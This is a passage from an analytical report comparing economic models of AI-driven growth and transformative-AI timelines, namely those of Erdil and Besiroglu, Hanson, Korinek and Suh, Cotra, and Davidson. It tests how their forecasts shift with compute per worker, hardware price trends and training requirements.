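| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 150% | 129% | 65% | 8% |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 30% | 10% | 21% | 7% |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 6% | no sustained growth | 5% | 4% |

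Erdil and Besiroglu also point out that if AI systems consume nothing that counts towards gross world product, all the growth has to appear as higher consumption per person. More workers making the same goods may not raise consumption per person as easily as a growing population raises total output. They think output could still grow a lot this way, even without new technology, since bringing everyone up to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply it many times over.

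### Can anyone buy that many workers?

In the model's first year, a US economy saving 20% and putting 70% of its investment into AI would spend $2.8 trillion on digital workers at a constant price. Worldwide spending on AI chips was about $240 billion a year in late 2025, and a twelvefold jump in demand would raise prices, perhaps a great deal.

Recent demand has already raised GPU rental prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35. A Chinese-language news report, 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), put the twelve-month rise at nearly 60% by November, though some analysts attributed the increase to tight credit. The shortage may be easing, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess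 of supply.

If the cost of an AI worker rose 60%, growth in the central case would fall from 30% to 22%. A tenfold rise would bring it down to 6%. Price increases of the size seen so far therefore affect the projection less than the uncertainty in compute per worker does. But those increases came from a much smaller rise in spending than the model requires.

The number of chips is a harder limit. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million workers at the brain's computing speed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the stock of AI chips, a narrower category, at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. At 40% utilisation these could run 14 million workers, while roughly 3.5 billion people are in work worldwide. Epoch AI's token-based estimate for OpenAI is 7 million workers. It concludes that current stocks of computing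 power are too small for explosive growth, even with AI that could fully replace people.

If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have recently, there would be as many digital workers as human workers after about six years. A tenfold rise in compute per digital worker would delay this by two and a half years. If chipmakers cannot expand faster, investors' willingness to save more would not shorten the delay.

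### When the tasks left to people matter more

So far AI has been able to do everything. Erdil and Besiroglu also have a separate model in which a share f of tasks stays with people. (*GATE* instead lets this share shrink as training compute grows.) Output depends on the labour applied to each task, I, through the substitution parameter ρ:

Y = A × (average of I^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Before automation, people spread evenly over all the tasks, and output is A × I. Now suppose that AI supplies unlimited labour for every task outside f. If ρ is below zero, those tasks drop out of the average, because an infinite number raised to a negative power is zero. People move to the remaining tasks, where each now gets I ÷ f. The average becomes f × (I ÷ f)^ρ, and raising it to the power 1/ρ gives the rise in output, (1/f)^(1 − 1/ρ), which the paper writes as

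f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

With a quarter of tasks left to people and ρ at −2, output rises eightfold. With 5% left and ρ at −0.4, it rises 36,000-fold. The paper calls the first case pessimistic because published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour imply a ρ between −1.2 and −0.14. But those estimates are for two broad inputs in the US economy, and individual tasks may be harder to substitute for one another. An eightfold rise counts as explosive growth only if it happens within about eight years.

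This formula does not include the cost of an AI worker because it assumes AI labour is unlimited. Comparing the two constraints requires a finite number of digital workers. The table shows the factor by which output rises when ρ is −1, assuming that people help with the automated tasks whenever that is useful.

| Digital workers per human worker | 5% of tasks left to people | 10% left | 25% left |
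|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 87 | 55 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 294 | 93 | 15.9 |
| Unlimited | 400 | 100 | 16 |

With ten digital workers per person, automating half of the last 10% of tasks adds almost nothing to output, while a tenfold fall in compute per worker multiplies output by five. With a thousand digital workers per person, automating those tasks triples output, while a tenfold fall in compute per worker adds 7%.

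Human labor replaces compute as the tighter limit when the number of digital workers per person passes ((1 − f)/f)^(1 − 1/ρ). If ρ is −1, this threshold is 81 when a tenth of tasks remain for humans and nine when a quarter do. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker, the world's AI chips could run about one digital worker for every 250 people, so compute is by far the tighter limit now. If the number of digital workers per person grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take about 11 years to reach 81 and a little over eight to reach nine.

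Compute per worker can also change f. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest counting a task as unautomated if AI costs at least as much as a person to do it. An AI worker with $15,000 of hardware costs $5,000 a year over three years, before electricity, which is less than almost any American employee. At ten times the compute, it costs $50,000 a year, close to an ordinary American salary and far above wages in most of the world. People would then keep doing many tasks that AI could do, and the tenfold error would reduce output through both constraints.

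## Hanson, Korinek and Suh: growth when the pace of technology is fixed in advance

Erdil and Besiroglu hold hardware prices constant, so growth in their model depends on what an AI worker costs at the start. Two other models assume steady technical progress at a pace that the modeller sets and nothing in the economy can change. In Robin Hanson's model, computers get cheaper every year. In a later model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, AI becomes able to do harder and harder tasks. In both models, a tenfold error in the compute an AI needs shifts the projected dates but doesn't change long-run growth, while the pace of progress can change the dates and long-run growth.

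### Hanson's switch from helping people to replacing them

Hanson (1998) announced a first version of his model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. In the full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), output comes from labour (L), ordinary computers (M) and all other capital (K), which includes education and training:

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

A is the general level of technology. Hanson deliberately chose conservative exponents. They add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%.

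Labour is the number of people plus the number of machine workers. An ordinary computer makes people more productive, while a machine worker replaces a person. Investors buy both at the same computer price, which halves every two years. They start buying machine workers when a person's wage covers a machine worker's yearly cost, which is the interest on its price plus its loss of value. At 10% interest and the rates on the day of purchase, a $100,000 machine worker costs about $45,000 a year, of which $35,000 is lost value. If prices halved every year instead, the same machine would cost $79,000 a year, because an investor would gain more by waiting to buy.

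Until that point, wages rise with output per person. Afterwards they follow the cost of a machine worker down, unless customers insist on human service for some things. (People can still grow richer if they own a steady share of the machines.)

Growth follows from the equation

growth = (a + h × n + m × d) ÷ (0.5 − m)

where a is the growth of general technology (1% a year), n is population growth (1.5%) and d is the rate at which computer prices fall (35%). The exponent on human labour is h, and m is the exponent on everything investors buy at computer prices. Before the switch, h is 0.25 and m is 0.02, which gives growth of 4.3%. After it, machines take over labour's exponent, so h is zero and m is 0.27. Growth jumps to 45%, and world product doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. (Compounded over a full year, 45% becomes 57%.)

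### Faster and slower price falls

After the switch, each extra percentage point in the rate of price decline adds almost 1.2 percentage points to growth. The table applies Hanson's equations to other rates of decline. The last column shows how much later the switch comes if a machine worker needs ten times as much computing.

| Time for computer prices to halve | Growth before the switch | Growth after the switch | Delay from a tenfold higher cost |
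|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.8% | 86% | 3.1 years |
| 2 years (Hanson's value) | 4.3% | 45% | 6.1 years |
| 2.5 years | 4.0% | 37% | 7.6 years |
| 5 years | 3.4% | 21% | 14.6 years |
| Prices never fall | 2.9% | 4.3% | 169 years |

Growth above 30% a year requires prices to halve at least every 3.2 years. The recent improvement in AI chips, 49% a year, would give growth of 51%. Adding a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency would bring growth to 180%, a sixfold rise in output every year. That figure is so high mostly because Hanson assumes that investors can get new machines immediately.

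If computer prices stay constant, growth after the switch is only 4.3%. Erdil and Besiroglu get explosive growth at constant prices because doubling labour and capital doubles output in their model. Hanson's model has diminishing returns, so computer prices must keep falling to compensate. If all three exponents are 20% higher, and general technology improves more slowly so that growth before the switch is unchanged, growth after the switch rises from 45% to about 150%. Halving computer prices every year instead of every two years raises it from 45% to only 86%.

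How strongly returns diminish therefore matters as much as the hardware trend. Hanson's exponents give a 23% weight in output to inputs that nobody can build more of. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put natural resources' share of output below 5%, which suggests that Hanson's central case is conservative.

### A tenfold error in the cost of a machine worker

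Before the switch, the cost of a machine worker falls by 35% a year while wages rise by 2.8%, so the gap between them closes at about 37% a year. A tenfold higher starting cost therefore delays the switch by 6.1 years, and a tenfold lower one brings it forward by the same amount. If wages didn't rise, the delay would be 6.6 years. Trammell and Korinek point out that rising wages would eventually make machine workers worth using even if their price never fell. In Hanson's model that could take a very long time, as the bottom row of the table shows.

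Compute per worker doesn't appear in the growth equation, so growth after the switch is 45% however much compute a machine worker needed at the start. Compute per worker does affect the level of output. If one of two otherwise identical economies has machine workers that need ten times as much compute, it produces a twelfth as much as the other once both have switched, and that ratio stays constant. Estimates of compute per worker differ by a factor of up to 250,000, which changes the date of the switch by up to 33 years.

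How fast prices fall affects when the switch happens as well as the growth rate. If a machine worker costs a thousand times the wage today, the switch is nine years away if prices halve every year and 44 years away if they halve every five years.

A forecast based on price alone fits recent experience poorly. Hanson noted that long-standing hardware trends would make brain-sized computers cheap by about 2025. That was roughly right, since by late 2025 hardware matching Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's computing power cost much less than an American's yearly pay. But people still do most jobs, and world product isn't doubling every year or two. Hanson's model assumes that computers can do any job at some price, so it has no date on which anyone invents machine intelligence. On that view, a machine able to replace a person in every job still costs more than the person, because current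 software would need far more computing than a brain does, if it could do the work at all.

In the simplest version, machines become competitive in every job at once. Hanson also lets people's advantage over computers differ between jobs, so that computers take over jobs one by one. Suppose computer prices halve every two years, output per person grows 22% a year, and, with jobs ranked by people's advantage, that advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th. Machines then go from doing 25% of jobs to doing 75% in four years. By the same equations, each further factor of ten between those two jobs adds another four years. Differences between jobs can therefore lengthen the transition by as much as an error in the average cost can delay it.

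### Korinek and Suh's moving frontier

That spread is the main subject of *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. Korinek and Suh break jobs into small, unchanging tasks and rank them by the FLOP a machine needs for each. An automation frontier moves up the ranking at a constant growth rate. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below the frontier.

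Once the frontier has passed a task, one unit of capital does as much of it as one worker, however much compute the task takes. The compute requirement therefore determines when machines can do a task but does not affect the cost of running them afterwards. Compute per worker has a broader role in Hanson's model.

The tasks complement one another, with a substitution parameter of −1. While people are scarce, output is

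Y = A ÷ (F² ÷ K + (1 − F)² ÷ L)

where F is the share of tasks that machines can do. The simulations start with F at 61%, 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, and A at 0.5. Workers receive 66% of income.

As F rises, the same capital is spread over more tasks and people crowd into fewer. Once F ÷ (1 − F) reaches K ÷ L, people are no longer scarcer than machines, and they go back to sharing the automated tasks. The wage then drops to what a unit of capital earns. With the starting stock of capital, this happens when machines can do 82% of tasks, and the wage falls to 64% below its initial level. More capital postpones the drop, so Korinek and Suh describe wages as depending on a race between automation and investment.

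They simulate four scenarios:

- In "business as usual", there is always a harder task, and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages nearly keep up.
- In "baseline AGI", there is a hardest task, and the frontier reaches it in 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation, after which output grows by 18% a year.
- In "aggressive AGI", full automation takes five years. Wages collapse after about three, and the rise in growth comes sooner.
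- In "bout of automation", machines quickly take over a large share of tasks but an endless tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once investment has made people scarce again.

The timelines of 20 and five years come from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's range for the arrival of AGI, not from an estimate of how much compute the hardest task needs. If the frontier doubles every two years, like chip performance under Moore's law, it grows a thousandfold in 20 years. If it doubles every six months, as the compute in the largest training runs did for a decade, it grows a trillionfold in that time. Korinek and Suh mention both trends as models for the frontier. If every task needs ten times the expected compute, full automation comes 6.6 years later with the slower trend and 1.7 years later with the faster one. Growth after full automation is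 18% in either case.

### A faster frontier or a longer tail

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) attributes the differences between its scenarios to two causes, the complexity of tasks and the speed of AI progress. When the tail of hard tasks is endless, only their combined effect matters, which is the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Doubling the frontier's growth rate then has the same effect as halving the number of orders of magnitude over which the hard tasks are spread.

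In the long run, output grows at twice that yearly share or at 18%, whichever is lower. The table shows results for three paces and three tails. Wages grow as fast as output unless noted. The left-hand column has the longest tail and would reproduce business as usual with a two-year doubling time.

| Frontier doubles every | Each tenfold advance automates 6.4% of remaining tasks | 50% of remaining tasks | 75% of remaining tasks |
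|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4% | 18%, wages collapse | 18%, wages collapse |
| 2.5 years | 1.6% | 17% | 18%, wages grow 3% |
| 5 years | 0.8% | 8% | 17% |

If the distribution of task complexity has a long tail, output growth is proportional to how fast the automation frontier advances, but if the tail is short, cutting the doubling time from 2.5 years to one adds almost nothing to growth and can make wages collapse. Wages grow fastest when machines automate 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Korinek and Suh show that a planner could keep wages rising in the baseline scenario by slowing automation from about year 14, though this would eventually sacrifice nearly all of the economy's potential output.

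Growth stops rising at 18% because capital becomes the limit. If machines suddenly became able to do every task, output would at first rise by only 31%, since the number of machines would be unchanged. The ceiling on growth depends on how much a unit of capital produces, how fast it wears out and how willing people are to save. Doubling the amount a unit of capital produces, for example, would raise the ceiling to 43%.

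Hanson's model has no such ceiling because a dollar buys more machine workers every year. In Korinek and Suh's model, progress lets capital do harder tasks but never makes it cheaper. Hardware price-performance has kept rising, so their 18% is probably too low if that continues after full automation. Hanson's 45% is too high if machine workers also need robots and buildings, whose prices fall much more slowly than chip prices.

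Scarce resources can limit wages and growth even when there are always tasks that only people can do. When Korinek and Suh give minerals a 10% share in production, wages in their business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years. Labor loses its scarcity value after 25 years, and the economy gradually stops growing.

### The case against a fixed trend

Restrepo's model also takes the growth of computing as given. In *Discussion*, a published comment on the model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that this assumption hides important dynamics on the way to AGI. They urge modellers to explain how the economy produces compute. Part of their evidence is that progress in ordinary processors has slowed. The price for a given performance fell 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. At the later rate, growth after Hanson's switch would be about 14%. AI chips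 have improved far faster recently, but Thompson and colleagues argue that they face the same physical limits.

A fixed trend can also be too slow. In the ten years after Hanson's switch, output grows ninetyfold and the machine workforce almost 3,000-fold, yet computer prices fall no faster than before. An economy that large could pay for far more chip research. Epoch AI's *GATE* lets investment and research respond to such growth.

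Hanson tried a simple form of feedback, in which technology improves with production experience. With this feedback, cutting the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241, as if machines had taken over a little of people's work, shortens the doubling time of world product from 16 years to 13 months. With the fixed trend, the same change shortens it only to 14 years. At 0.24, steady growth is impossible and output accelerates without limit. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's simulation, output goes to infinity shortly after year ten when machines can also do research.

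Hanson says he fixed the pace of technology because he wanted conservative estimates that nobody could blame on a peculiar feature of the model. This makes sense for measuring the effect of a faster trend, because with feedback as strong as in his experiment, a tiny change in any parameter can outweigh the effect of the pace of hardware progress. But the estimates are conservative only if feedback speeds technology up. If chips approach physical limits faster than extra research can push those limits back, a fixed trend is optimistic.

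Investment responds in both models, since people choose how much to save and which machines to buy. But Hanson fixes the path of computer prices in advance, and Korinek and Suh fix the path of automation. Restrepo instead fixes the quantity of compute, so extra demand raises its price rather than its supply, which fits a period of chip shortages better. Wages in his model settle at the value of the compute needed to replace a worker, instead of falling every year with the price of computers. If replacing a person takes ten times as much compute, that person's long-run wage is up to ten times higher.

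## Cotra: the date of transformative AI under a steady fall in hardware prices

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses hardware, software and spending to calculate a date for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster. The models of Hanson and of Korinek and Suh do not calculate when capable AI will arrive. Cotra estimates how many FLOP it would take to train such an AI, then finds the year in which a developer could afford them. Because the training requirement is very uncertain, she gives it a probability distribution, and the forecast is a probability for each year.

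### From the brain to a training requirement

The calculation starts from compute per worker. Cotra puts the human brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, like Carlsmith, and assumes that an AI built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much. She assumes that a neural network has one parameter for every 30 FLOP/s or so, which gives this AI about 3 × 10¹⁴ of them. Larger networks need more training examples, and with her central values the formula is

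training requirement = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is compute per worker in FLOP/s and P is the number of parameters. The last two terms give the number of training examples, about 6.5 × 10¹⁴. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds the AI works on each example before feedback shows whether it did well. Predicting the next word in a text takes about a second, while learning new skills as efficiently as a person does might take months or years per example. Cotra considers any horizon length from one second to 32 years plausible and calls it her biggest source of uncertainty.

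For a horizon of about nine hours, the middle of that range, the formula gives 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Her full calculation draws each term from a range and gives a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. She also considers three other "anchors", based on the human genome, a human lifetime and all of evolution. The last two columns of the table give her assumptions about how much software improvements lower each requirement after 2020.

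| Anchor | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Halves every | Level by 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: computing a brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 10²⁶ |
| Short horizon: 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 3 years | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Medium horizon: 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 × 10³¹ |
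| Long horizon: 9 hours to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10³⁴ |
| Evolution: computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 10³⁶ |

She gives most weight to the three horizon anchors and leaves a 10% chance that the true requirement is higher than all of these.

An AI that needs more compute to run also has more parameters, and so needs more training examples. The training requirement rises with compute per worker (F) to the power 1.8, so a tenfold error in F changes the requirement 63-fold. Under the genome anchor, the number of parameters is fixed, so the same error changes the requirement only tenfold. *GATE* and Davidson's model use the same method to set their training requirements, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), so an error in the brain estimate would carry over to them.

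Compute per worker affects the forecast date only through training, since the forecast leaves out how many copies of the AI the world could run. This omission hardly matters with a nine-hour horizon, because chips that could finish the training run in a year could then run about 650 billion copies. If each copy needed ten times the compute, the training run would be so much larger that its chips could run 4 trillion. With a one-second horizon, however, the chips could run only 20 million copies at the original compute per copy, and a shortage of computing power could hold back the economic effects for years after training.

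### What a developer can afford

Like Davidson, Cotra multiplies price-performance, spending and software efficiency. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that she models all three as S-shaped curves, which grow at a steady rate and then level off.

Cotra forecasts that hardware price-performance will start at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, double every 2.5 years, and level off by 2100 after improving by about six orders of magnitude. As a check, she lists improvements that could make computing 144 times cheaper in about 20 years, which amounts to a doubling every 2.8 years. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of three, designing chips for AI a factor of six, and cheaper production and research costs spread over longer product lives a factor of eight. Part of the factor of six comes from using 8-bit numbers, a gain that chipmakers have already made. She considered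 her hardware forecast the one most likely to contain errors that an expert could spot, especially for the years after 2040.

Cotra assumes that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output, or roughly $200 billion. After that, spending grows by 3% a year with the economy. Cotra based the 1% limit on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

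**Software.** Cotra started from a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for the same result halved every 16 months. She expected slower progress on transformative AI because researchers cannot measure their progress towards it directly, so she chose the halving times in the table above.

### Years per factor of ten

Davidson reports that Cotra's method gives a date of 2043 if training requires 10³³ FLOP, 2050 if it requires 10³⁶ and 2062 if it requires 10³⁹. His own model gives 2038, 2044 and 2050. In Cotra's method, the first thousandfold increase delays the date by seven years, or 2.3 years per factor of ten, and the second delays it by 12 years, or four years per factor of ten.

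Delays lengthen when spending growth slows. If spending doubles every two years, and hardware and software each double every 2.5 years, effective compute grows by 1.3 doublings a year and takes 2.6 years to increase tenfold. If spending grows at only 3% a year, effective compute grows by 0.84 doublings a year and a tenfold increase takes 3.9 years. If software then reaches its limit too, a tenfold increase takes 7.5 years.

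Spending can't be the whole explanation, though. If it doubled every two years, it would reach $200 billion in 2040, before the earliest of the three dates. Software probably explains some of the rest, because Cotra assumes slower software progress for most of the lower anchors. This delays the date for 10³³ FLOP and brings it closer to the next one.

### Faster and slower hardware

The table below repeats the calculation with three rates of hardware progress. It uses steady growth instead of S-shaped curves, and software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years from 2020 without limit. At Cotra's rate, this simpler version gives 2040 and 2051 for the first two requirements, compared with 2043 and 2050 in Davidson's comparison. The last two columns show delays for an AI that would otherwise need 10³⁶ FLOP.

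| Price-performance doubles every | 10³³ FLOP affordable | 10³⁶ FLOP affordable | Delay if the training requirement is 10 times higher | Delay if compute per worker is 10 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 2037 | 2045 | 3.0 years | 5.4 years |
| 2.5 years | 2040 | 2051 | 3.9 years | 7.1 years |
| 5 years | 2044 | 2060 | 5.2 years | 9.3 years |

The pace of hardware progress changes the date by seven years if training takes 10³³ FLOP and by 15 years if it takes 10³⁶. Uncertainty about the brain has a larger effect. Around a central requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, varying the estimate of the brain's computation from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s moves the date from 2038 to 2066, and varying the horizon from one second to 32 years moves it from 2036 to 2069.

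Superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with strong records in earlier contests, were less optimistic than Cotra about hardware prices and spending. They expected compute prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years, starting from $35 million in 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put these numbers into Cotra's model, along with the tournament's forecast of faster software progress. The median date moved from 2050 to about 2090, with spending growth making the most difference.

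Which slowdown causes the longer delay depends on the training requirement. In the simpler calculation, slower spending growth alone delays 10³³ FLOP by six years, and slower hardware progress alone delays it by three. For 10³⁶ FLOP, slower spending growth causes a five-year delay and slower hardware progress a six-year delay. Hardware matters more at the higher requirement because in Cotra's forecast the rapid growth in spending ends around 2040, while hardware keeps improving for decades.

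### Revisions and criticism

Cotra's best-guess inputs gave a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her estimates of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% with conservative inputs, 18% with best-guess inputs and 45% with aggressive inputs.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. AI had progressed faster than she expected, and training on short horizons looked more promising. She had also adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI.

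One of her changes raised the 2025 figure for hardware almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, without changing the price trend. As Hadshar explains, the original forecast used an older chip at its rental price, but newer chips were two to three times as powerful and large companies paid a third to a half of that price. Developers were also getting about half of their chips' rated speed instead of a third. In the simpler calculation, this correction alone brings the date for 10³⁶ FLOP forward by about four years.

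The new figure was close to the actual value. At late-2025 prices, a chip running for three years at 40% of its rated speed performs about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar with 8-bit numbers, or half that with 16-bit numbers, excluding the cost of electricity and buildings.

Critics mostly objected to the anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, distrusted them and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably find better ones first. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* objects that most of his criticism targets assumptions the report explicitly avoids. Yudkowsky's argument is still a good reason to treat the dates as late estimates, since a method that needs far less compute would make them earlier.

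The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's conclusion mostly follows from assuming that hardware will keep improving, and that the apparently complicated model depends on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that the model uses single fixed rates for hardware and software progress. Its spread of dates therefore reflects uncertainty about the training requirement but not about the trends.

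### The forecast against events to 2026

Both criticisms have held up well, although the guess that failed was about software. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra's growth rates for spending and price-performance were roughly right. But software efficiency improved by about 200% a year, while she had assumed about 30%. She based that estimate mainly on progress in image recognition, which turned out to be a poor guide to progress in the most advanced AI.

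The retrospective puts actual growth in effective training compute at 10.7-fold a year, against an expected 3.6-fold. GPT-3, the largest language model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, 13 orders of magnitude short of 10³⁶. Closing that gap takes 23 years at the expected rate and less than 13 at the actual one, so the date moves from 2043 to about 2033 if spending keeps growing at its recent pace until then.

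The choice of anchors has mattered less than critics expected. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates, since the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. It also argues that the shortest horizons are now ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds but hasn't transformed the economy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the horizon in Cotra's formula is the time between rounds of feedback in training, and an AI trained on short examples may learn to do much longer tasks.

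It is too early to tell whether Cotra's date is right. World output growth has not sped up tenfold, but Cotra's best-guess inputs gave only an 8% chance that training a transformative model would be affordable by 2030.

Faster software progress also makes the forecast less sensitive to compute per worker and hardware prices. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a tenfold error in compute per worker changes the training requirement 63-fold but moves the date by less than two years. If spending has levelled off, but software still improves threefold a year and price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, the same error moves the date by about three years, compared with seven at Cotra's original rates. Changing the hardware doubling time to 1.5 or five years alters that shift only slightly, to 2.6 or 3.3 years.

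## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model: what happens when compute requirements change

Cotra's forecast fixes the paths of hardware, software and spending in advance, so AI does not speed its own arrival. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model keeps her idea of a training requirement but adds weaker AI systems that arrive earlier, take over part of the work and help develop more capable ones. Changing the training requirement shifts the model's date for full automation by years. Changing only compute per worker by a factor of ten shifts it by roughly a year or not at all, unless training turns out to need little compute.

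### From one training run to the next

In each time step of the model, the effective compute in the largest training run so far determines which cognitive tasks AI can do. AI takes over those tasks in hardware research, software research and the production of goods and services wherever there is enough compute to run it, and people move to the tasks that remain. Better chips, better software and higher output all enlarge the next training run, after which AI can take over more tasks. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, general technology and the number of workers follow fixed paths, so the only research AI speeds up is in hardware and software.

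Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. From then on, the people and equipment in hardware research grow by 17% a year instead of about 4%, and the people in software research by 25% instead of 20%. The share of the world's compute used by the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap of about 10%.

AI's help in research and production shortens the takeoff in Davidson's model. In the best-guess run, AI goes from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in five years. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* repeats the run without that help, and the transition takes 14 years.

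### The equations

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simplified equation for output:

Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5 × (1 − f)) × C^(0.5 × f)

Y is gross world product, K is capital, L is the number of people working, C is the effective compute that runs AI workers, and f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI does. When f is zero, this is a textbook equation with capital and labour. When f is one, compute has replaced labour entirely.

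The model can account for compute per worker by dividing compute (C) by it, which gives the number of digital workers. If each worker needs ten times as much compute, output falls by 21% when AI does a fifth of the tasks and by 68% when it does all of them.

Those losses are overstated for a world with plenty of AI workers. In the full model, scarce tasks can limit total output, with a substitution parameter of −0.5, and some tasks always need physical capital. Davidson guesses that even unlimited AI workers would raise output only about sixfold until the economy built more machines and buildings. Near that ceiling, a tenfold change in the number of AI workers makes little difference to output.

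Hardware research follows a simple rule:

price-performance ∝ (cumulative research spending)^5.2

In the model, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings about 5.2 doublings of price-performance, a 37-fold improvement. This estimate comes from data on graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Data for 1970 to 2018 give 6.7 doublings, while data for 2008 to 2018 give 4.3. The model also lowers the number of doublings towards zero as chips approach physical limits. For software, each doubling of cumulative spending brings only 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

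If cumulative spending on hardware research grew by 17% a year, price-performance would double every nine months. Cumulative spending can't grow that fast as soon as investors recognize AI's economic potential, because the total includes decades of earlier spending. Its annual growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10%, so price-performance at first doubles only about every three years.

The model calculates the amount of research done each year using the same division of tasks between people and AI. Capital's exponent is 0.5 in output, 0.3 in hardware research, and zero in software research, so AI affects research earlier than it affects output. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, AI adds more to research than rising human effort does once AI performs about a quarter of the tasks. For spending on chips, the threshold is about 45%.

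Higher output and cheaper computing then add to the stock of chips:

next year's compute = this year's compute + Y × share of output spent on compute × price-performance

The largest training run gets a share of this stock, and multiplying by software efficiency gives its effective compute.

Some of the starting values now look slow compared with recent progress in chips and software. Davidson deliberately assumed that software efficiency doubles only every 2.5 years before the wake-up, and he estimated that assuming faster doubling would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

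### Three training requirements

Davidson ran the model with three training requirements. He also changed the FLOP gap each time, so the differences in dates are not due to the training requirement alone. The table adds the effective compute needed for 20% of tasks and for 6%, the point at which investment in AI speeds up. Both values are calculated from the curve in the model's code.

| Training requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | FLOP gap | Needed for 20% of tasks | Needed for 6% of tasks | Full automation |
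|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁹ | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 10³² | 5 × 10³⁰ | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 10³³ | 10³¹ | 2050 |

A thousandfold rise in the requirement delays full automation by six years, or two years per factor of ten. From the second row to the third, however, the requirement for the hardest tasks rises a thousandfold while the wake-up requirement only doubles. If the gap stayed at four, a requirement of 10³⁹ would put the wake-up at 5 × 10³³ FLOP and full automation after 2050. A requirement of 10³³ with the same gap would put full automation before 2038. Changing the training requirement alone therefore moves the date by more than the 12 years in the table.

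There are good reasons to change the compute requirement and the gap together. A low requirement limits how wide the gap can be, because the AI of 2023 was already fairly close to that requirement and still could not do 20% of tasks. A high requirement probably means that some tasks need very long training, while others can be learned with much less compute.

The gap is hard to estimate. Davidson guesses that it is about five orders of magnitude, based on the differences between successive language models. A comparison of human brain size with IQ scores suggests about two, but it ignores how uneven AI's abilities are. He considers anything from one to eight plausible.

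Widening the gap while holding the training requirement fixed makes the transition longer, but full automation arrives sooner. Suppose training AI that can do all tasks takes 10³⁶ FLOP, and the gap widens from four orders of magnitude to five. AI that can do 20% of tasks then needs 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³². If effective training compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year before that stage, the world reaches it two and a half years sooner. Going from 20% to full automation now takes one more order of magnitude, which adds a year and a quarter at 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, the average in the best-guess run. The transition therefore lasts six and a quarter years instead of five, and full automation comes a year and a quarter earlier.

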